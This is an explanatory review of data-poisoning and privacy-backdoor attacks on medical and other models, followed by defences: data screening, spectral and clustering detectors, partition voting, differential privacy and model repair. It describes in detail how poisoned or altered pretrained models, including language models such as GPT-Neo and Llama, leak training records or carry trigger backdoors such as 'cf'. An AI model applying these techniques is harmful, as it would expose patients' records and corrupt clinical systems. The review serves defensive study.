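These experiments used one public dataset of everyday photographs. To try the attack on a hospital, someone who had stolen a patient's X-ray would have to get mislabelled copies into a public dataset before the hospital downloaded it. The hospital might find the copies if it searched for duplicates across its public and private data. An attacker could use a similar-looking image instead, which reduced the true-positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6 in the experiments.

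A dishonest partner in a joint project can add poisoned data without holding any particular record. In another CIFAR-10 test, the attacker supplied half of the training images and gave them all the same label. This made the other party's images in different classes stand out. The true-positive rate across the honest party's data rose from 9% to 16%, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker could identify half of those images at a false-positive rate of 3%, compared with 24% without poisoning. Two hospitals can use cryptography to train on their combined records without showing them to each other, but this doesn't stop one of them from choosing harmful labels.

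### Pretrained models altered to leak membership

Developers may spot mislabelled copies when they check their data. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who alters a pretrained model before the hospital downloads it, without changing the hospital's data. The attacker has the target records and some similar data but can't influence the fine-tuning, and can query the finished model but not see its weights.

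For image models, the attacker trains the downloaded model further to minimise

α × error on ordinary records − (1 − α) × error on target records

where α sets the balance between the two aims. The first term keeps the model useful. The second makes it unusually bad at the target records. If the hospital fine-tunes on one of those records, the error on it falls sharply, and otherwise it stays high. Language models needed the opposite treatment. The attacker made the model memorise the targets, and fine-tuning then reinforced the ones in the hospital's data while the model tended to forget the rest.

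The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is ten times the rate in the main *Truth Serum* results.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Clean starting model | Altered starting model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-Neo, Wikipedia text with inserted personal details | 5% | 87% |
| ClinicalBERT, MIMIC-IV with invented patient records | 56% | 91% |

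The last row is the only medical test. The MIMIC-III notes originally used to train ClinicalBERT came from the same hospital as the fine-tuning data. The researchers created 150 short records, each linking a fake patient to a rare disease, and chose 75 as targets. A made-up name next to a disease absent from the earlier training data is easy to memorise, which may be why the attack already worked so well on the clean model. Real notes with the names removed would probably be harder to identify.

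The altered ClinicalBERT also predicted hidden words better than the clean version, before and after fine-tuning, probably because the attacker had trained it further on similar notes. A hospital that compared the two might well choose the altered one.

The attack's success depends on how the hospital fine-tunes its model. Training only a small adapter for GPT-Neo lowered the attack's true-positive rate from 87% to 33%, and storing the weights at lower precision as well lowered it to 7% or less. Hiding most of the model's word probabilities from users reduced the rate only to 45%. Records that the attacker hadn't targeted also leaked more. The paper gives their true-positive rate as 0.664%, apparently a typo for 66.4%.

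### Weights that store whole records

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, went further and recovered the fine-tuning examples themselves. They built "data traps" into a pretrained model. Each trap is a small unit that stays inactive for nearly every record. When a record does activate it, the next training step changes the unit's weights by an amount proportional to that record. The attacker knows the starting weights and can recover the record x by a simple division:

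x = change in the unit's weights / change in its threshold term

The same training step then switches the trap off, so that later records don't overwrite the stored one. To set the thresholds, the attacker needs only a rough idea of what the private data looks like, which similar public data could provide.

The researchers tested the attack on an image model and a language model that victims might download. They fine-tuned the models on public datasets of photographs and questions, not medical data, and recovered dozens of examples. The images were grey and slightly uneven but recognisable, and some of the sentences were nearly perfect.

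This version requires the final weights, which an attacker would have if the hospital released its model. Without the weights, the team could recover an image from a simple network using fewer than 10,000 queries. They also designed a backdoor that needs only queries to reveal with certainty whether one chosen record was in the fine-tuning data.

However, the traps work only if the hospital fine-tunes the whole model, and the alterations reduced the model's accuracy. In the simplest design, a trap fails to switch off if the model happens to classify the captured record correctly. The chance of this is about 1 in C for a model with C possible answers, so it would be about 1% for a model that distinguishes 100 types of object but about 50% for one that only predicts whether a patient has pneumonia.

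### Recovering scans during federated learning

Federated learning gives a dishonest central server a better opportunity to expose patient records, because hospitals send it their weight changes after each round. Chang and colleagues tested this with five simulated hospitals, each holding 400 images. The server could alter the model it sent out and read each hospital's update separately, but had no direct access to the images.

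The server's operator collected public images of the same kind as the hospitals' scans and used them to build two extra layers at the front of the model. These layers stored information about the training images in their weights, much like the data traps. The simulated hospitals trained the altered model as usual and returned their updates. The operator then used equations to recover one hospital's images from its first update.

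The attack recovered 308 of 400 chest X-rays and 239 of 400 brain scans, and the recovered images were almost identical to the originals. The images treated as private came from two public datasets, so no real hospital's records were involved. Chang and colleagues did not report a test without the public images or with images from a clearly different population, so the experiment doesn't show how much the public data contributed. The attack required the server to add layers to the model, and a hospital should have been able to spot these by comparing the model it received with the agreed design.

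## Screening data before training

A hospital can look for altered records before it trains its final model. It can check where each file came from, run statistical tests for unusual groups of records, or compare every record with a few that experts have verified. These methods examine the training data, unlike the knowledge-graph check, which looks for false claims in a model's answers.

File checks are easy to run and give definite results, but their scope is narrow. Statistical tests are good at finding simple backdoors but miss some better-hidden ones. Filtering data with these tests can also remove genuine records, especially those of unusual patients.

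### What a file check proves

A dataset's provenance is who made it, which version it is, and what has happened to it since. A hospital should choose a fixed version of each public dataset, record the version number, and keep its own copy. Otherwise a later download under the same name could contain different images, and nobody could tell which ones the model was trained on.

The hospital can then compute a cryptographic hash of each file and compare it with the publisher's. A match shows that the file is identical to the one the publisher hashed, but not that the original was sound. If somebody mislabelled 200 X-rays before the first release, those files will still pass the check.

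The source of the published hashes also matters, because someone who reposts an altered dataset can compute and post new hashes for the altered files. In a signed release, the publisher signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for altered files. However, the publisher may have unknowingly signed poisoned records.

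Hospitals need to check file hashes before they resize or convert any images, since both change the files. They can then use perceptual hashes to find near-identical images across the private and public data. Two copies of one scan with different labels may result from a clerical error or be part of a membership inference attack.

Downloaded models need checking too. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that tampering with a model's weights may leave no trace in any training data, so screening the data cannot reveal it.

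### Spectral signatures

An authentic file can still contain poisoned records, so the hospital also needs to test its contents. The two best-known tests begin by training a trial model on the suspect data. A model must detect the trigger to learn a backdoor, so its internal calculations for the poisoned records should have something in common.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following procedure:

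1. Train the trial model on all the data.
2. For each record x with a given label, take the list of numbers R(x) that the model computes in one of its last layers.
3. Subtract R̄, the average list for that label.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector.
5. Score each record by its squared distance from the average in that direction:

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

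6. Remove the records with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose 5% of the X-rays labelled "healthy" show disease and contain a trigger. The model reacts strongly to the trigger, which pushes these X-rays to one side of the average, and v points roughly towards them. In tests, the method failed on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between pictures hide the pattern.

The detector was tested on CIFAR-10, a public set of photographs. The attacker could read the training data, knew the model's design and training method, and inserted mislabelled images with a small mark. In one test, these were 500 pictures of planes with an added grey pixel and the label "bird". A model trained on this data classified 89.8% of planes with that pixel as birds. The detector removed all but seven of the 500 pictures, and after retraining the rate fell to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% for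 a model trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues also proved that the method can separate the two groups if

squared distance between the groups' averages ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The fewer the poisoned records, the further they must lie from the rest. If their share falls from 5% to 0.5%, the required distance becomes about 3.2 times as large. Narcissus altered only 0.5% of a class, so this guarantee would cover it only if the altered images stood out very clearly.

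As with TRIM, the user has to estimate how many records are poisoned. The detector then removes 1.5 times that number from every class, because the user doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With ten classes and an estimate of 250, it would remove 3,750 images. If the estimate were correct, at least 3,500 of those images would be genuine.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also examined a trial model's internal numbers, but they split the records in each class into two groups. They compressed the numbers from the last hidden layer to ten per record, then applied k-means, which assigns each record to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.

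The method always splits a class into two groups, even when the class is clean, so the hospital must decide whether one of them is poisoned. Their relative size is one clue. In the study, clean classes often split fairly evenly, although some split 70/30, while poisoned classes usually split into a large genuine group and a small poisoned one.

In a slower but more reliable test, the team trained another model without the suspect group and used it to label the records in that group. The group was probably genuine if most of the new labels matched the recorded ones, and probably poisoned if most differed.

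The attacker in these experiments could alter training records and labels but could not control training. On a public set of handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of records correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on road signs or film reviews.

A medical label such as "no pneumonia" covers many kinds of patient, which might confuse a test that splits each class in two. To test mixed classes, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9, and Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets". Both detectors still found nearly all the poisoned images. But those images came from an entirely different class and had the wrong label, which made them easier to separate.

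The study did not examine two ways the relabelling test could fail in a hospital. In a clean-label attack, the second model's predictions would probably match the labels, so the test would treat the group as clean. If scans show an unusual but genuine form of a disease, a model not trained on that form might classify them as healthy, and the hospital would then treat them as poisoned.

### The two detectors combined on chest X-rays

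*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, September 2026) tested both methods on medical images. The training set was PneumoniaMNIST, a public collection with 4,708 training X-rays, each only 28 pixels wide, and no private hospital data. Tamang ran the same tests on CIFAR-10 for comparison.

The attacker could alter images and labels but not the training procedure. The trigger was a bright square three pixels wide in one corner. For the X-rays, the attacker added the square to films showing pneumonia and relabelled them as normal.

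The combined score gave equal weight to a record's spectral rank within its class and whether clustering had flagged it. The table gives averages over five runs. AUROC here measures how well a method ranks poisoned records above clean ones.

| Data and poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned records caught by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
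| X-rays, 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| Photographs, 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Photographs, 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| Photographs, 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

Clustering raised no false alarms in five runs on clean X-rays. On clean photographs, it raised none in three runs but wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. Tamang could not explain the difference.

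The combination beat the spectral method on X-rays, but the study does not show that it beat clustering. At the 10% rate, clustering caught 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays with no false alarms. That is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.998, slightly above the combined score's 0.996.

Tamang also tested a stricter rule that flagged a record only if both detectors did. In one run at the 5% rate, this rule caught 145 of 235 poisoned X-rays, while clustering alone caught all 235. Neither method flagged any clean X-rays. The stricter rule could flag only the top tenth of each class by spectral rank, which was about 145 X-rays in the "normal" class.

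The spectral method may have worked better on X-rays than its AUROC scores indicate. Because Tamang ranked records within each class, the most unusual clean X-rays in the pneumonia class ranked as high as the poisoned ones in the normal class. Even if every poisoned X-ray had ranked at the top of its class, the AUROC at the 5% poisoning rate would have been about 0.94, which is what Tamang measured.

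Both detectors failed on photographs at the 10% rate, although the backdoor worked almost perfectly. The attacker had added 5,000 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, and the clustering rule ignored any group larger than 35% of its class. Tamang does not explain why the spectral detector failed, but the formula suggests a reason. When half a class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned images, so both groups are about equally far from it.

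Attackers could exploit the 35% limit most easily in a small class. If 1,000 of a hospital's 100,000 records showed a rare disease, relabelling about 540 other records as that disease would exceed the limit while poisoning only 0.54% of all records.

The X-ray results are encouraging for screening out crude attacks that use wrong labels. But the square covered about 1% of each tiny image, and Tamang did not test a subtle trigger such as FIBA's slight changes in shading.

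### Attacks that get past the filters

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned images had no visible trigger and no obviously wrong labels. The detector searched only this class and could flag 135 images, but in most tests it flagged none of the poisoned ones.

Attackers can also design poisoned records to evade the filters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) introduced three attacks that evaded several common filters, including ones based on training error, nearest neighbours and singular vectors. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade defences, had failed against the same filters. In February 2026, Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported in *Phantom Transfer* a form of poisoned text that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

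*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no filter can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature that happens to be rare. The researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats, and the resulting model tended to classify people wearing hats as cats. The altered pictures were plausible and correctly labeled. Spectral signatures and clustering both assume that poisoned records stand apart in the model's internal representations, and an attacker who knows this can try to make them blend in.

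### SAGE and a small trusted set

A defender can compare suspect records with a trusted set. Most methods that do this need 100 or more verified clean records. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that used only 22 verified images, two of which were known to be poisoned.

SAGE first trains a model on a separate public dataset, CIFAR-100, so that pictures of the same kind of thing get similar lists of numbers. It then compares each suspect image x with every image j in the trusted set and calculates

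p(x) = Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) · g_j / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j))

Here sim measures how similar the two lists are, g_j is 1 for a known poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much extra weight the closest matches get. The result is a weighted share of poisoned images among the suspect image's closest matches. SAGE removes the image if this share is 0.5 or more. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or about 0.09.

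The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 500 of its 50,000 training images altered. The attacker could change images slightly but not their labels, and aimed to make the model misclassify one particular image. In some tests the attacker also knew the pretrained model that the victim would adapt. These attacks succeeded between 15% and 100% of the time without a defence, and at most 5% of the time after screening.

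SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 altered images on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, and 35% to 51% of those were clean. This means it wrongly removed about 1% or less of all the clean images.

Backdoors were harder to stop. SAGE cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%. It cut the success rates of three attacks that used Nguyen and colleagues' method of choosing images from 90%–94% to 27%–46%. Activation clustering cut Narcissus's success rate further, to 4%, but had almost no effect on the other three attacks.

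The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. In one comparison, SAGE wrongly removed about 200 images when the clean examples were drawn equally from each class, and between 1,500 and 2,200 when they were chosen at random. A hospital would therefore need verified examples of every diagnosis, including rare ones.

SAGE would need at least two confirmed poisoned records, which is a serious obstacle because nobody has documented a real attack on a clinical model. People may not be able to find these records by eye. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of subtly altered images with correct labels. They also warn that SAGE may perform worse on medical images because its comparison model was trained on everyday photographs.

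### Using private records to judge public ones

Before a hospital uses its own records as the trusted set for screening public data, someone would have to check a sample of them carefully, because staff can alter the records and honest mistakes are common. Privacy law limits who may open the records to do this.

A detector that flags every difference from the private set can raise false alarms even if that set is perfect, because untampered datasets can contain very different patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people aged 65 or over made up 11.9% of patients in ChestX-ray14, 32.3% in CheXpert and 62.6% in PadChest. If a hospital with patients like PadChest's screened ChestX-ray14, the age difference alone would make the total variation distance between the hospital's data and ChestX-ray14 at least 0.5. The detector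 might flag thousands of younger patients without finding any tampering.

Harmless features of medical images can resemble backdoor triggers. When Yu and colleagues tested backdoors triggered by a black edge, ordinary medical images set them off more than 40% of the time. A filter that searched for such edges would flag many genuine scans.

A hospital could train a model on verified private scans and use it to find public scans whose labels look wrong, for a doctor to review. This might catch false labels, but it would miss most clean-label attacks.

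Comparing similar patients should also reduce false alarms. The hospital could compare older patients with other older patients, and portable X-rays with other portable X-rays. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes a related method that screens each subgroup of each class separately. It removes a suspicious set from one subgroup at a time, retrains the model, and tests it on verified clean data before continuing. Neither Tamang nor Han and colleagues used private hospital records to screen a public dataset, so it is unclear how well any of this would work.

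### The cost of false alarms

As with the knowledge-graph check, most flags may be false alarms when real problems are rare. For example, if 200 of 100,000 records are poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of clean records would flag 180 poisoned records and 1,996 clean ones.

| | Records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 200 | 180 |
| Clean | 99,800 | 1,996 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,176 |

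Only about 8% of the flagged records are poisoned, and the detector misses 20 poisoned records. If the hospital deletes everything the detector flags, it loses about 11 genuine records for each poisoned one it removes. The detector would still flag 2,000 records if none were poisoned, so a long list of suspicious records is not evidence of an attack.

Knowing where records came from can make the flags more useful. If 80,000 of these records are private, and the hospital has good reason to think that any tampering is in the 20,000 public ones, it can screen only those. The detector would still catch 180 poisoned records but would flag only 396 clean ones, so about 31% of the flags would be correct. However, this screening would miss any tampering with the private records by the hospital's own staff.

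Cutting the false-alarm rate helps even more. At a rate of 0.1% across all 100,000 records, about 64% of flags would be correct. Clustering had an even lower false-alarm rate on Tamang's X-rays, but the rate was over 3% in two runs on clean photographs, so a hospital can't count on it being low.

### Why filters remove rare cases

Filters are likely to wrongly flag some patients' records more often than others'. Many filters look for records that are hard for a model to learn or that lie far from the rest of their class. Poisoned records can have these features, but so can genuine records from patients with rare diseases or from small minority groups.

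In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested EPIC, a filter that removes records whose effect on training is unlike that of the others. They used public pictures of birds and celebrities, not medical data. The attacker could add or alter between 1% and 2% of the training images and knew which groups were easiest to learn. EPIC removed nearly all the poisoned images, but it also removed most of the smallest group of genuine images, at about the same rate.

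The damage hardly showed in overall accuracy. In one test on celebrity faces, where blond men were the smallest group, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 40.5% when EPIC ran normally and 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from removing images of underrepresented people. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases.

A similar loss could be hard to see in the 100,000-record example. Suppose 1,000 of the clean records show a rare disease and the detector flags 300 of them. Those 300 could be among the 1,996 false alarms, so the overall false-alarm rate would still be 2%. The hospital would lose 30% of its clean examples of the disease, while the whole training set would shrink by only about 2%.

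Giving extra weight to records the model finds difficult is a common way to help small groups, but it can also help an attacker. In another test on faces, the backdoor worked 97.7% of the time when poisoned images also got the extra weight, and 0.3% of the time when the researchers prevented this.

Trusted sets of clean records may not solve the problem. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect that sets of 10 to 1,000 randomly chosen records will often contain too few minority cases. A balanced set might work better, but many hospitals lack verified examples of rare diseases.

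Some research supports reviewing suspicious records instead of deleting them. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024) notes that in very unbalanced datasets, filters can mistake rare or difficult cases for wrongly labelled ones. Its method sends some of the rejected records to experts for relabelling. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) argues that dropping rare records harms a model and that collecting several labels for each would be better. Both papers address labelling errors, not deliberate poisoning.

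## Training and testing methods that limit the effect of poisoned data

A hospital that screens its training data may still miss some altered records. It can train the model in a way that gives those records less influence, or repair and monitor the finished model. Two of the training methods have mathematical guarantees, but these often cover only a handful of altered records. In experiments, the methods have sometimes stopped much larger attacks than the guarantees cover. They can also make the model less accurate, especially on rare diagnoses.

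### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed training many models on separate parts of the data, so that each record influences only one of them:

1. Software calculates a number from each record's own content and uses it to assign the record to one of k parts.
2. The hospital trains one model on each part.
3. Every model votes on a new patient, and the answer with the most votes wins.

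A record's part depends only on its own content, so an attacker who adds a record cannot move other records into different parts. Adding or removing one record can therefore change at most one vote.

Suppose a hospital uses 50 parts, and the models vote 40 to 10 that an X-ray shows pneumonia. Each vote the attacker turns narrows the gap by two. After 14 turned votes the result is 26 to 24, still pneumonia, and the fifteenth produces a tie. In general, the number of added or removed records that cannot change the result is

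r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here r is 14, or 15 if ties favour the winner.

The hospital can calculate r even if its data already contains false records. If an attacker added no more than 14 false records, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

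Altering a record counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the new version to another. A limit of 14 therefore covers only seven altered records. Copies cause a similar problem, because a scan and a resized copy would usually go into different parts. An altered scan that had spread through several merged datasets could therefore change several votes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which extends the method to linked records, bases its guarantee on how many parts one change can reach.

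### What splitting costs

Levine and Feizi calculated these limits using only public image sets. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which the vote was still guaranteed to be correct for half the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
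| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the training data into more parts can in principle raise the limit, but each model then learns from less data and the majorities shrink. On the photographs and the traffic signs, using more parts lowered both accuracy and the limit.

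The traffic signs give a rough idea of what might happen with a rare disease. Each sign had about 900 images on average, so each of 50 models trained on about 18 of them, and each of 100 models trained on about nine. If a hospital had 1,000 cases of a rare disease, each of 50 models would get about 20. A disease is probably harder to learn than a traffic sign, and in a training set of 100,000, those 20 cases would be mixed with 1,980 other records. If most of the models miss the disease, the vote will miss it too, and the guarantee will only make that wrong answer harder to change.

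Protecting against the 200 altered records in the earlier 100,000-record example would require splitting the data into at least 400 parts, even if all the models voted the same way and each alteration affected only one part. Each model would then train on two or three of the rare cases.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried the method on 1.28 million small photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Accuracy on the test images fell from 52.5% with a single model to 18.3% with a vote of 16 models. When 100 guesses were allowed per image, it fell from 97.0% to 83.2%. They suggest first training one model on a small share of the data to see how small a part can be before accuracy becomes unacceptable. At this stage, a hospital would need to check accuracy on rare diagnoses separately.

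Wang and Feizi made each of the 16 models narrower, and training them all took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model. Predictions were slower, taking 78 to 119 seconds for 50,000 images instead of about 14.

### Protection beyond the guarantee

Wang and Feizi also planted backdoors. Their attacker put a black square on randomly chosen training images and changed their labels, but did not control training. The table gives attack success rates for a square 16 pixels wide and for a single pixel.

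| Poisoned images | Large square, one model | Large square, 16 parts | One pixel, one model | One pixel, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

With 16 parts, the guarantee cannot cover more than eight changes. Yet the vote almost completely stopped the one-pixel backdoor even when the training set contained 3,843 poisoned images. The poisoning rate in each part was about the same as in the whole set, but each model was trained on only about 240 poisoned images, apparently too few to learn such a faint trigger. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned records can matter more than their share. The large square was much easier to learn, and about 24 poisoned images per part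 were enough. At that number and above, the vote made almost no difference.

### Guarantees with fewer parts or none

When models trained on separate parts of a dataset vote on an answer, the usual calculation of how much poisoning they can tolerate assumes that a single false record can change a model's vote. This is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many wrong labels it would take to change each model's vote, then find the fewest an attacker would need to change the combined answer. On CIFAR-10, ten models assessed this way tolerated up to 26.5% more wrong labels for the median image than 1,000 models assessed the usual way.

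If the data were split into ten parts, each model would train on about 100 of the 1,000 rare cases instead of one. However, the method protects only against wrong labels, not altered images. Also, the exact version of the calculation applies to an idealised network of infinite width.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) do not use splitting in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They write the attack, the entire training process and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack within a set limit. The result is exact for one choice of starting weights and record order, but the method has so far worked only on small linear models.

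### Keeping trusted records in every part

A hospital that trusts some of its data may not need to split all of it. Levine and Feizi tested a version of the method that defends against attackers who can change labels but not images. Each model learns from all the images without their labels, then from the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.5% for the ordinary method, which also splits the images. The predictions for half the test images would stay the same despite up to 392 wrong labels.

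A hospital could apply the same reasoning to a mix of private and public data, although these studies did not test this design. It would put all its verified private records in every part and split only the public records among the parts. The limit would still hold for changes to the public records, because the proof requires only that each record an attacker can change is used to train at most one model.

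If 80,000 private records were kept whole and 20,000 public ones were split into 50 parts, each model would train on 80,400 records. If 800 of the 1,000 rare cases were private, each model would train on 804 of them, compared with 20 if the private records were split too. The gain is smaller when most of the rare cases are public. In the skin-tumour example, with 40 private images and 400 public ones, each model would train on 48 instead of about nine.

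This design would need about 40 times as much training as a single model of the same size. It also depends completely on the private records being accurate, because one false record would be in the training data of all 50 models. A shared pretrained model carries the same risk, since a backdoor in it could affect every vote.

Another option is to split the data by source. In *SafeNet* (2022), each organisation in a joint project contributes a model, the models vote on each prediction, and the guarantee depends on the number of dishonest organisations rather than the number of false records. A hospital group could treat a public archive as one more member, so that even 20,000 altered records in it could change only one vote. But if the archive held 400 of the 440 tumour images, the other models could easily outvote the one that had seen most of the examples.

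### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Developers mainly use it against privacy attacks such as membership inference, but the same limit applies to a false record. The usual method changes each training step:

1. Select a random batch of records.
2. For each record, calculate the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error on it (the gradient).
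3. Clip the gradient, which means shrinking it to a fixed length C if it is longer.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and update the weights.

A mislabelled record often produces a large gradient because it contradicts the rest of the data. Clipping reduces the size of that gradient, and adding noise masks much of the record's remaining effect on the model.

The guarantee compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For any set B of possible results,

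P(result in B, trained on D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in B, trained on D′) + δ

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of misreading a certain patient's scan. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, altering one record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%.

For k altered records, the factor becomes e^(kε), a rule that *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) calls group privacy. Three altered records could raise the 1% chance to as much as about 20%. With five, the upper limit is 148%, which doesn't restrict the probability because it is above 100%. With 200, the factor is about 7 × 10⁸⁶.

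*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) applies the same bound to a measure of how far the model is from what the attacker wants. With ε = 1, the bound shows only that an attacker must alter at least three records to cut this measure to a tenth of its original value.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter limits on the effect of poisoned data by tracking the clipping and noise through every training step. The guarantee can also cover a small trigger if the hospital adds noise to each patient's input. To use this guarantee, a hospital would have to train many models and count how often they gave each answer. The experiments covered only handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The paper also reports that an earlier guarantee did not account for the growing effect of several changes at once.

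### Measured effects and the cost in accuracy

Private training can work much better than its guarantee suggests. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-3B on a public dataset of 67,349 sentences from film reviews, which contains no private records. The attacker inserted the trigger "cf" into some sentences and changed their labels, but had no control over training. The BadCLM attack on clinical notes also uses "cf" as one of its triggers. The table gives attack success rates.

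| Poisoned sentences | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | over 99.9% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned sentences, the backdoor almost disappeared, even though the formal limit was already meaningless at that number. With 3,367, the backdoor worked about as well as it did without the defence. Waheed and colleagues explain that so many similar records act like a genuine subgroup, so limiting each record individually does not remove the direction they share.

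An ordinary model trained on clean data was 95.8% accurate. Private training lowered accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1. Other studies have reached different conclusions. Waheed and colleagues cite one in which private models were more vulnerable than ordinary ones, and another that attributes the protection to clipping alone.

Results on film reviews are weak evidence of how much accuracy a model would lose on medical data, so a hospital would have to measure the loss on its own task. Accuracy is likely to fall most for small patient groups. If a batch of 500 records includes five patients with a rare disease, their gradients can together contribute at most five times the clipping limit, while the noise is the same as it would be for a group of 495. Clipping also shortens the long gradients of unusual patients, just as it does those of false records.

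The guarantee covers only the records used in private training. If the hospital starts from a downloaded model that contains a backdoor, private fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove it.

Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, which uses a language model to identify words that are improbable in context and deletes them from both the training text and new inputs. The attack success rate stayed between 6.8% and 8.3% regardless of how many sentences the attacker had poisoned, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Clinical notes would be harder to filter because ONION might also delete genuine abbreviations.

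### Repairing a model after training

A hospital that suspects a backdoor in a finished model can try to repair it with a trusted set of verified records. It can fine-tune the model on those records, or prune the parts of the network that respond weakly to them, because some of those parts may serve only the backdoor. Unlearning searches for small input changes that act like a trigger, then trains the model to answer correctly despite them. DePLe is a repair of this kind for prompts only.

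The results of repairing a poisoned model depend heavily on where the trusted records come from. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven repair methods against seven attacks on public image sets. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images. The trusted set was 5% as large as the original training set, which would be 5,000 verified records for a training set of 100,000.

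Repairing a backdoored model with clean images from its own training set preserved accuracy best, but sometimes left the backdoor in place. For example, plain fine-tuning on these images worked poorly against a trigger blended faintly into the whole image. Unseen images could remove such a backdoor more effectively, probably because they changed the weights more. But accuracy fell noticeably when the unseen images were synthetic or came from another collection, and even when they differed only in brightness. Methods that changed only a few weights reduced accuracy less than those that retrained more of the model.

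A hospital repairing a downloaded model has difficulty because its own scans come from different machines and patients than the original training data. Wei and colleagues propose adjusting trusted images until they resemble the training data, using the suspect model as a guide. This improved results in their tests, none of which used medical images.

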